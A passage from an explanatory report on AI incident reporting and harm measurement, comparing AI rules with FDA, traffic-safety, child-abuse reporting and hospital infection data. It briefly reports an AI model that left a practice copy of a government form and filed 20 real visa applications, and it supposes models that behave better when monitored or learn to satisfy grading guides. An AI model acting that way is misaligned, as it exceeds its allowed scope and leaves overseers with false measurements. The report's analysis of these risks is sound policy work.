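The breach led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to push for strengthening it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

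GovAI's plan, the most detailed, would extend the duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the worst events, rules on which data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent. Developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

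Federal agencies have already written definitions that could support a broader reporting duty. In October 2026 three of them, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance for developers on incidents in training and testing. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. In one episode that resembles this, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. None of the applications were processed, so a rule that required companies to report only damage would probably miss the episode.

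There are good arguments for keeping the duty narrow. California's legislators wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report a developer submits, which takes time. If thousands of minor reports arrived, officials might overlook a serious one, and according to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how to triage incident information.

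Broader reporting duties also increase companies' legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies might respond by writing less or investigating less. GovAI proposes a trial of *safe harbors*, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The Commission already tells companies that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop others from using the facts in court.

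Counting near misses would give a regulator far more events for tracking trends than counting deaths, but someone at each company has to judge whether an event came close enough to harm to qualify. Those judgments can vary between companies and loosen or tighten over the years. Deaths are easier to define consistently, but for most AI failures they are too rare to show a trend. A regulator could ask for fast, detailed reports on severe events and simple periodic totals for common ones. Medicine has decades of experience with this arrangement, including one bad failure.

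### When a side effect is no longer unexpected

American drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a report within 15 days if a patient has a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that kill, threaten life, put someone in the hospital or cause lasting disability. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, a case in which liver tissue dies is still unexpected.

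Serious reactions that the label already lists go into periodic reports instead. Companies file these reports every three months for three years after approval, then once a year. The rule lets reviewers look first at reactions that might be new, which makes sense if the aim is to discover unknown dangers.

Companies must send the FDA fast reports only for serious side effects that aren't on a drug's label, which makes those reports useless for tracking known harms. Suppose a drug causes 40 cases of liver failure every three months, and companies report all of them within 15 days. The FDA then adds liver failure to the label. The number of fast reports drops from 40 to zero, though just as many patients are harmed. The cases still reach the FDA's database through periodic reports, so an analyst who counts every report can recover the trend, with a delay of up to about a year.

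The European Union's main database of drug side effects no longer has separate reporting rules for expected and unexpected reactions. Since November 2017, companies have had to submit all serious suspected reactions within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in Europe within 90 days. This produces more reports to process, but serious reactions are still reported quickly after doctors have learned about them.

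None of the AI laws described above explicitly exempts known failures, but a regulator overwhelmed with reports of familiar behavior might be tempted to add an exemption. The safest exemption would preserve a complete count of known failures, even if companies no longer had to describe each one.

### Surgical staplers

An exemption for known problems can hide a great deal, as it has with medical devices. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The agency publishes these reports in MAUDE, a database that doctors and researchers can search.

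From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers send spreadsheets every few months summarizing well-known problems with particular devices, instead of reporting each event individually. This was called *alternative summary reporting*. Deaths still required individual reports. The agency wanted its staff to spend less time reading nearly identical reports about risks they already understood and more time looking for new risks.

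The summaries didn't appear in MAUDE. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett reported in Kaiser Health News that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's internal database since 2016. The devices included surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. MAUDE therefore held fewer than 1% of the stapler reports filed that year.

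After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, one surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The problem barely appeared in the public record, partly because it was common knowledge in operating rooms.

The FDA published two sets of stapler figures in 2019. The first set came from individual reports and the second also included the summaries.

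| | January 2011 to March 2018, individual reports | January 2011 to December 2018, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | More than 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | More than 32,000 | 98,404 |

The second period is about 10% longer, which could explain most of the rise in deaths but not the tripling of malfunctions. The death count was already fairly complete because companies had to report deaths individually, while the exemption had kept about two-thirds of malfunctions out of the count. A researcher who followed only deaths would have had a steadier signal, but would have missed the frequent failures that might have prompted an earlier warning.

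The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. In 2021 it moved surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class. A separate program that began in 2018 still lets manufacturers summarize malfunctions of many devices, but not deaths or injuries. These summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events each one covers. Summaries made sense for reviewers, who didn't need 10,000 separate accounts of the same stapler fault, but surgeons still needed to know how many there were.

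Counting records can be misleading in both programs. One summary may cover hundreds of malfunctions, just as one entry in an AI incident database may cover thousands of fraud victims. When an exemption ends, the number of individual reports also jumps, even if malfunctions are no more common, because companies start to report separately the events they used to summarize.

### A higher threshold for crash reports

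A regulator can also make earlier and later counts hard to compare by changing the reporting threshold for all companies. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the simpler driver-assistance systems found in many cars. For automated driving, the order covered any crash with property damage, however slight. Companies had one day to report the more serious crashes and could report the rest monthly.

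The agency relaxed the order, effective June 16, 2025. Companies now must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. For driver-assistance systems, a crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed away. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one. The agency wanted to reduce paperwork and concentrate on crashes that mattered for safety.

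The later deadline only delays the data, but the higher threshold changes the count. Suppose robotaxis have 100 reportable crashes a month under the old rule, and 25 of them cause less than $1,000 of damage. The new rule lowers the count to 75 with no improvement in safety. If the fleet then drives a third more miles at the same crash rate, the count returns to 100, so crashes appear unchanged when they have risen by a third.

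Researchers can avoid much of this problem by counting only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag deployed or someone went to the hospital. These crashes are less frequent, so the trend will be noisier. Collecting reports under both the old and new definitions for a while would have shown how much the change affected the count. Without that overlap, any estimate of how many minor crashes dropped out of the data depends on assumptions about repair costs.

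Familiarity may play a part in changes like this. When automated vehicles were new, regulators wanted reports of every crash, however minor. As reports accumulate, those about minor crashes become less informative, and companies have a stronger case for looser reporting requirements. Regulators then change the rule so that fewer ordinary crashes have to be reported.

### A million reports about training data

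Companies can cause an equally large break in the data without any change in the law. US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they find it, but they don't have to search for it, so the number of reports depends heavily on how hard they look.

The center separately counts reports that involve generative AI. It received about 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it received 485,000, about 71 times the 6,835 it received in the first half of 2024. The New York Times and others presented the 2025 figure as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

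Most of the increase came from Amazon, which accounted for about 380,000 of the reports. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the center had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority of them from Amazon. The company had scanned data collected from outside sources to train its AI models, checking for matches with abuse images known to investigators. The reports were "AI-related" because Amazon planned to train AI on the data, and they didn't show that anyone had used AI to make the images.

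Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its scan to catch too much, which produced many false positives. The center complained that the reports lacked information about the material's source, so investigators could do little with them. Scanning training data is still worthwhile because it keeps abuse images out of the models, but the resulting reports don't measure the use of AI to abuse children.

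Without Amazon, the increase is much smaller but still large. OpenAI's reports also rose, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The company attributed the growth to more users, new features that accept images and greater capacity to review what it finds. The table assumes that the center classed all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related.

| Reports involving generative AI | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Growth |
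|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 6,835 | 485,000 | 71-fold |
| Without Amazon's 2025 reports | 6,835 | About 105,000 | 15-fold |
| Without OpenAI's reports either | About 5,900 | About 30,000 | 5-fold |

If Amazon also filed some of the 2024 reports, the growth in the last two rows would be higher. Even the fivefold rise may partly reflect better detection elsewhere, but it is too large to dismiss, and Amazon's scans can't account for it. Removing OpenAI's reports probably goes too far, since some involve users who did try to create or describe abuse.

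If Amazon finishes scanning its old training data, AI-related reports could fall by hundreds of thousands in a year, even if more people are using AI to make abuse images. Counting training data, user-uploaded images and AI-generated material separately would keep readers from mistaking such a fall for progress.

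## Harm rates measured inside AI services

Amazon's scans of training data show how a count of reports can jump when a company searches more material. A provider can avoid this problem by examining a random sample of its own traffic and publishing the share that contains a given harm. The share doesn't grow just because the sample does. It also doesn't depend on anyone complaining about the harm or finding it newsworthy, so in principle it should stay accurate as the harm becomes routine.

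### From conversations to a rate

The provider draws a random sample of conversations, or of *runs* if the product is an agent that carries out tasks by itself. A *classifier*, often a language model with written instructions, marks whether each one contains the harm. People label some of the same conversations to check the classifier. The provider then divides the number of positive cases by the number of conversations, messages or users in the sample.

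Anthropic followed roughly these steps to study emotional conversations with Claude, starting with 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations from 13 days in April 2025. The researchers had first tested their definitions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, some of which they labeled by hand. They revised the definitions and instructions until Claude's labels agreed with human labels more than 80% of the time. Requests to create content had made up a large part of the first test sample, and one revision excluded them because someone who asks for a story about a lonely man isn't necessarily lonely.

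A random sample is as likely to include the thousandth case of a harm as the first. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a platform's transparency report, in the strongest of their four tiers of evidence.

The choice of denominator still affects the trend. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a harm and each user has five conversations a week. Then up to 0.5% of users are affected each week. If users start having ten conversations a week, that share can rise to 1%, even though the rate per conversation hasn't changed. Agents raise a similar problem because one run can last a minute or a day. If runs get longer, the harm per run could rise even if the harm per hour stayed the same.

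### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The 0.15% figure for suicidal planning comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three kinds of distress. It also estimates how much less often ChatGPT's responses fell short of OpenAI's standards after the company updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's model at the time.

| | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in substandard responses, real use | Substandard responses on hard tests, before and after |
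|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23% to 9% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73% to 8% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50% to 3% |

The two prevalence figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who number about 800 million, is 1.2 million people.

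These prevalence figures measure how many people bring their distress to ChatGPT, which may have played no part in causing it. If more people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, the share of users in distress will rise even if its responses improve.

The figures on responses come closer to a harm rate. OpenAI judges responses against written guides to what ChatGPT should do, such as directing a suicidal user to a crisis line. For real conversations, though, it published only the relative improvement. A drop from 10% to 3.5% and a drop from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses. Outsiders can see that responses improved but can't work out how many people got a bad one.

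OpenAI's hard tests give absolute rates, including the widely quoted 91% compliance with its desired behavior in conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests can also overstate progress. Substandard responses about psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the tests but by 65% in real use.

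Whether a response is good is partly a matter of opinion, and clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They found that a newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o did.

OpenAI says its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable. A second set of estimates would therefore show a trend only if OpenAI measured both periods the same way. Any error in the first set also carries over to the national estimate by Mengesha and colleagues.

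### Harms that users rate highly

Provider measurements can detect harms that users don't recognize. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025. They measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own or act against their values. They found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the most common severe form was reality distortion, at roughly 1 in 1,300.

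The Decoder reports that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own judgment or values, and some wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings. A signal based on complaints would miss most of these cases, whether the harm was new or familiar.

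The classifier's only input is the conversation, so it measures potential for harm and can't show what a person went on to believe or do. Its results are also hard to compare with OpenAI's. The rate of one in 1,300 conversations, about 0.08%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users, and the definitions have little in common.

Some measurements can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. In a study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counseling conversations, typically for safety reasons. A lower figure next year could mean that users made fewer dangerous requests or that Claude let more of them through.

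### What providers can't measure from their logs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogs the problems practitioners have with this kind of monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, but does not estimate how large each problem is.

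Providers can observe only some of the harms involving their models. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no logs of how people use them. A developer that hosts its own model may still not know what happens inside other companies' products that use it. Logs also don't show why a user asked for something, and some harms appear only after months of use.

These gaps can distort a trend. If a chatbot's new safeguards drive its riskiest users to an open-weight model, the provider's harm rate will fall while the harm continues elsewhere. Fraud is even harder to measure this way, because the victim of a voice-cloning scam usually doesn't use the service that cloned the voice.

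Agents make harm rates harder to measure because their records may be scattered across many computers and monitoring long tasks is expensive. A model that can detect monitoring might also behave better while monitored, which would make the measured rate too low.

Other problems in the catalog make it harder for providers to interpret the data they have. People's use of a service drifts away from the conditions in which the provider tested its tools. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline, and one said that uncertainty in monitoring results is "in fact, ignored." The most basic problem is a shortage of *ground truth*, meaning labels reliable enough to check a classifier against. These labels are often late, expensive or unavailable for real conversations.

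### Correcting for classifier errors

When a harm is rare, even an excellent classifier can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

The size of the problem depends on two properties of the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Both real cases and false alarms contribute to the measured prevalence:

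measured prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI didn't publish its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so the values below are hypothetical. The table assumes a measured prevalence of 0.15%, or 1,500 flagged users per million, and a sensitivity of 80%.

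| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Real cases flagged per million users | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | About 500 | 0.06% |
| 99.95% | About 500 | About 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 99.99% | About 100 | About 1,400 | 0.18% |

The difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity between the second and third rows doubles the estimate. If specificity were below 99.85%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which would mean at least one input was wrong.

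An update to the classifier can therefore look like a change in harm. Suppose the true prevalence stays at 0.06% while an update improves specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%. The measured prevalence then falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, and a company could mistakenly report, in good faith, that cases had dropped by a third.

Changing a classifier's flagging threshold has a similar effect. In another post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. If a company used the same classifier to count cases, the count would go up as its protections improved.

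Measuring specificity precisely enough is hard. If reviewers checked 10,000 harmless conversations, they would expect about 10 false alarms at 99.9% specificity and 5 at 99.95%, and chance could easily hide the difference. It is more efficient to review the cases that the classifier flagged. If reviewers confirm 200 out of 600, the predictive value positive is 33%, and another version of the formula applies:

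true prevalence = measured prevalence × predictive value positive / sensitivity

With a measured prevalence of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 80%, this again gives about 0.06%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among many harmless ones. In the 99.9% row, the classifier misses about 125 cases per million, so 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases would contain about one missed case. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on cases the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They need to repeat this regularly because new slang or an influx of users who speak other languages can change both error rates.

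### How people's labels shift

The correction assumes that human reviewers apply a constant standard, but people's standards can shift with how often they encounter something. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% for some students, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue.

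The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also appeared in more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

In the experiment most relevant to a harm that is becoming routine, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call a given dot blue. Reviewers who see more and more harmful conversations might similarly start to dismiss borderline ones, so measured harm would grow more slowly than real harm. The evidence for a shift in this direction is thin, because it comes from 22 students looking at colored dots.

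Later work found that feedback can reverse the direction of this effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the experiment online, with the share of blue dots falling from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people again called more dots blue. When people learned from a message after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The same thing happened with rounded and bumpy shapes.

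Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are often saying "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. This fits earlier research in which people searching simulated airport X-rays missed far more weapons when weapons became rare.

By the same reasoning, reviewers who get regular feedback might label more cases as harmful when harm becomes common, though neither study tested this. A provider therefore can't assume that familiarity always shifts labels in the same direction.

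A better classifier could also shift reviewers' standards. Reviewers often read mainly flagged conversations, so the share of real cases they see depends on the classifier. In the table above, if true prevalence stays at 0.06%, raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% increases the share of flagged cases that are real from a third to about half. Reviewers would then see harm more often, even though it was no more common among users. A provider can reduce this effect by adding harmless conversations to what reviewers read, to keep the mix constant.

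A language model that classifies each conversation separately, under the same instructions, shouldn't drift in this way, since its input doesn't include the previous cases. But the standard can change when the provider replaces the model, or when people whose standards have shifted rewrite the instructions.

### Relabeling the same conversations

A provider can detect such drift by having reviewers and classifiers relabel the same conversations, called a *fixed reference set*, in every period. Because the conversations don't change, any consistent change in the labels must come from the reviewers or classifiers.

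Suppose reviewers label 200 of 500 reference conversations as harmful in the first year and 160 of the same 500 two years later, while the measured prevalence of harm in real use is 0.10% both times. The later figure would be about 0.125% by the original standard (0.10% × 200/160), so the harm rate has risen by a quarter. This adjustment works only if the reference set has about the same mix of clear and borderline cases as real conversations, because reviewers' standards shift mostly on borderline cases.

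Reviewers should get the reference conversations mixed in with their ordinary work, so that they don't judge them with special care. Engineers need to keep these conversations out of the classifier's training data, because a classifier trained on them could score well by having learned the answers. Reviewers' own training can also affect their standards. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people who had just finished a session with feedback kept applying its cautious standard in the next session, which had no feedback.

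A reference set goes out of date as people talk to AI about new things. The provider can add recent conversations each period while keeping enough old ones to compare periods. When it introduces a new classifier, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as a regulator can with a changed reporting rule.

### When hospitals counted their own infections

Reference sets and corrections are of limited use if the organization measuring harm benefits from a low number. A well-documented example is ventilator-associated pneumonia, a lung infection patients can develop while a machine helps them breathe. Hospitals reported their cases to the CDC, and the rate became a measure of their quality.

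Between 2006 and 2012, the reported rate of ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) fell by 71% in medical intensive care units and 62% in surgical ones. Metersky and colleagues checked this trend against data from an independent program that reviewed Medicare patients' charts. *VAP Rates Unchanged* (Robbins, 2016) reports that 10.8% of ventilated patients in that data developed the infection in 2005–06 and 9.7% did in 2012–13.

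The chart review covered 1,856 ventilated patients aged 65 and over, according to UConn Today's *Pneumonia Rates Linked to Hospital Ventilators Have Not Dropped, Says Study* (2016). The sample is fairly small, and the 95% confidence interval for 2012–13 runs from 5.1% to 14.9%. The true rate could therefore have fallen substantially, but a drop as large as the hospitals reported would have left it at around 3% to 4%, below that interval. Differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the gap. Metersky thought biased reporting by hospitals was the most likely explanation.

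Hospitals could have produced this bias without fabricating data. The old definition relied on signs that leave room for judgment, such as changes in a chest X-ray or in a patient's secretions. *Comparison between a clinical diagnosis method and the surveillance technique* cites research in which different criteria gave rates from 4% to 42% for the same patients. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2016) write in *Does ventilator-associated event surveillance detect ventilator-associated pneumonia in intensive care units?* that hospitals under pressure to reduce infections applied the criteria more and more strictly. More than half of intensive care units in non-teaching hospitals eventually reported no cases.

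In 2013 the CDC switched to a more objective measure, the *ventilator-associated event*. Klompas, Branson and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia*, explain the definition. After at least two days of stable or falling settings, a patient must need a sustained increase in support from the ventilator. Either of these changes counts if it lasts at least two days:

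- The lowest daily pressure that the machine maintains in the lungs between breaths rises by at least 3 centimeters of water.
- The lowest daily oxygen concentration rises by at least 20 percentage points.

Software can check these numbers automatically, which leaves less room for a hospital's judgment. But Klompas and colleagues report that only about a quarter to a third of events that meet the new definition are due to pneumonia. Fan and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that the new definition caught about 42% of the cases that met the traditional one. The CDC gained a more consistent signal of serious complications but a less direct measure of the infection it originally tracked.

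AI providers have similar room for judgment. OpenAI wrote the guides that define a good response, then used them both to train its model and to measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to build a product, and the clinicians' ratings provide some independent support for the result. But a model could learn to satisfy the guides without helping users as much as the scores suggest. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this concern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

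An AI provider could follow the CDC's example by also tracking events that need little interpretation. For a coding agent, it might count how often users restore files within an hour of the agent deleting them. The count would include some files restored for harmless reasons and miss losses that users never noticed, but the provider couldn't lower it just by reading the definition more strictly.

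### Outside audits and privacy

People outside the reporting system found the hospital discrepancy by reading patients' charts. An AI auditor could do the same by drawing a sample of conversations, labeling them without seeing the classifier's labels, and calculating the classifier's error rates. The auditor should choose the sample because a provider could leave out awkward cases.

The conversations most useful to an auditor are also among the most private. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, a harm that occurs in 0.15% of them would appear about 15 times, too few to measure its rate precisely. To check the classifier efficiently, the auditor would instead need to read hundreds of conversations that the classifier flagged or almost flagged. For suicide, many of these would be written by people in crisis.

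Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them, and that automated tools for finding personal information miss much of what is sensitive. The law may also bar providers from sharing logs without users' consent, or providers may have promised business customers not to share them. Reading the conversations on the provider's premises would make a leak less likely, but a stranger would still be reading them.

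Reference sets also reduce users' privacy, because they work best if a provider keeps the same conversations for years. A provider could instead use conversations that users agreed to donate, or ones written for the purpose, but neither would represent ordinary use as well as a random sample.

Tools such as Clio, which Anthropic used to study emotional conversations, expose less user data by having a model summarize patterns across many conversations. The NIST report describes this as a tradeoff between privacy and granularity. An outsider who receives only totals can check the arithmetic but not whether the classifier labeled a particular conversation correctly.

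Auditors can test an AI service without private data by posing as users. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude this way and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis or self-harm, even if they then tried to change the subject. If testers repeated the same scripts every few months, they could check a provider's claim that its responses were improving. But they couldn't tell from these tests how many real users were in crisis, or how often real conversations went wrong in ways the scripts didn't cover.

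## Estimating unreported harm and exposure

People outside an AI company can't read its logs, but they can estimate how much harm goes unrecorded. Epidemiologists estimate unreported cases of disease by comparing two incomplete lists of cases, by multiplying reported cases by a factor from special studies, or by surveying the public. Each method gives a reporting rate, but calculating a harm rate also requires an estimate of exposure.

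### Overlap between two lists

*Capture-recapture* comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably held about a quarter of the lake's fish.

With lists of cases, a case that appears on both lists plays the part of a marked fish. Suppose the lists have n1 and n2 cases and share m. The share of the second list that is also on the first, m/n2, estimates the first list's reporting rate. Dividing n1 by that rate gives a total of n1 × n2 / m. This tends to come out too high when the lists are short, so researchers often use Chapman's formula, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*:

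N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For lists of 120 and 80 cases that share 32, the estimated total is 121 × 81 / 33 − 1, or 296. The two lists together hold 168 different cases, so about 128 are on neither. The reporting rate is about 41% for the first list and 27% for the second.

*Legionnaires' disease* applies the formula to a severe lung infection in Wallonia, Belgium, in 2012. Public health inspectors had received notifications of 29 cases and hospital laboratories knew of 40, with 26 on both lists. The estimated total was 45, so the inspectors had received notifications of about 65% of cases.

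The method also works with news-based lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates with The Counted, a database that The Guardian compiled mainly from local news. For 2015, The Counted had 1,086 deaths that fit the official definition and the certificates had 523, with 487 on both lists. The estimated total was 1,166, so The Counted included 93% of the deaths and the certificates recorded 45%. A news-based database can therefore be nearly complete for a dramatic harm if its staff set out to find every case.

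*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* gives six conditions for using the formula. All cases must be real and fit the same definition, and the lists must cover the same place and period. The population must be closed, all cases must be equally easy to capture, researchers must recognize every case that appears on more than one list, and the lists must be independent.

Feldman and colleagues removed 60 deaths that didn't fit the official definition, then looked up the rest by name in a national death index. They couldn't find 95 of them and had to assume that death certificates recorded these at the same rate as the others. Some cases were also easier to capture than others, since the certificates omitted the police's role in 86% of deaths that didn't involve a gun, compared with 53% of gun deaths.

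AI incident records would be harder to match because many don't name the victim. If an analyst recognized only 24 of the 32 shared cases in the first example, the estimate would rise from 296 to 391. Very small overlaps also cause problems, as *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* warns. Reducing the overlap between the lists of 120 and 80 from three cases to two would raise the estimate from 2,449 to 3,266.

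### Two databases that use the same news

AI incident databases break the independence condition, which requires that a case on one list be no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on largely the same sources. A deepfake scam will probably appear in both if it makes national news and in neither if no reporter hears about it.

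Suppose the lists of 120 and 80 cases share 60 because both copy the same news.

| | Independent lists | Lists that copy the same news |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cases | 32 | 60 |
| Cases on at least one list | 168 | 140 |
| Estimated total | 296 | 160 |
| Estimated cases on neither list | 128 | 20 |
| Estimated reporting rate of the first list | 41% | 75% |

The extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* warns of the same problem in disease records.

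Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 200 of them reach the news, and two databases collect cases from news reports. One database picks up 60% of those 200, and the other independently picks up 40%. The lists then have 120 and 80 cases and share 48. The formula gives an estimate of 199, which is very close to the number of incidents that reached the news but only a fifth of the true total.

If incidents then double to 2,000 while the share that journalists cover halves, 200 still reach the news and the estimate stays at 199. Comparing two news-based databases therefore can't reveal a drop in that share, however carefully an analyst matches the records.

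Feldman and colleagues note that news-based databases of police killings contain nearly identical cases, so comparing two of them would have suggested almost complete coverage whether or not it was true. Death certificates were a better comparison, though police supply information to both journalists and the officials who certify deaths. To allow for this, the team assumed a strong dependence between the two sources, like the one found between lists of homicides in Syria, which raised the estimate to 1,233. Their *Correction* (2017) cites an earlier estimate of 1,250 deaths a year, which also adjusted for dependence but used older government data.

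A third list makes it possible to model some of the dependence, and *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* cites advice to use at least three. But three may not be enough. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied drug treatment, arrest and probation lists of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. Four statistical models fit the data perfectly, yet their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000 people. The highest estimate implied that 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible.

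The problem was that officials sent people from one list to another, for example from probation to treatment, which Jones and colleagues call *precapture*. It is like adding some fish from the first catch to the second, which creates overlap that doesn't help estimate how many fish are in the lake. The same thing happens if a volunteer finds an incident in one AI database and submits it to another.

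A news-based AI database would be better paired with records that don't depend on journalists, such as court decisions for fake citations or bank records for voice-cloning fraud. Privacy would make the bank records hard to match to the database's entries.

### Multipliers from special studies

Researchers can also estimate a reporting rate by following cases through each step between illness and report. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, did this for swine flu. They used surveys and outbreak investigations to find what share of cases passed most of the steps, and assumed a range for the last one. These are their ranges for patients who weren't in the hospital:

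| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| A sick person seeks medical care | 42–58% |
| Someone takes a specimen | 19–34% |
| The specimen goes for confirmatory testing | 20–30% until May 12, then 5–15% |
| The test detects the virus | 90–100% |
| The confirmed case reaches the CDC | 95–100% |

Multiplying the midpoints for the period up to May 12 gives about 3%, or one report for every 33 cases. The number of cases per report is called the *multiplier*. Over the whole period, the median multiplier was 79. The team estimated that the 43,677 reported cases represented about 3 million illnesses (range 1.8 million to 5.7 million).

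The multiplier for estimating illnesses from reports of patients outside the hospital rose from 33 to 84 after May 12. Mild cases had become too numerous for laboratories to confirm individually, so new guidance told them to focus on hospitalized patients. Reports of patients outside the hospital rose about sevenfold from the first period to the second, but applying the two multipliers gives an 18-fold rise in illness. Reporting of hospitalized patients was far more complete, with one report for every 2.7 cases.

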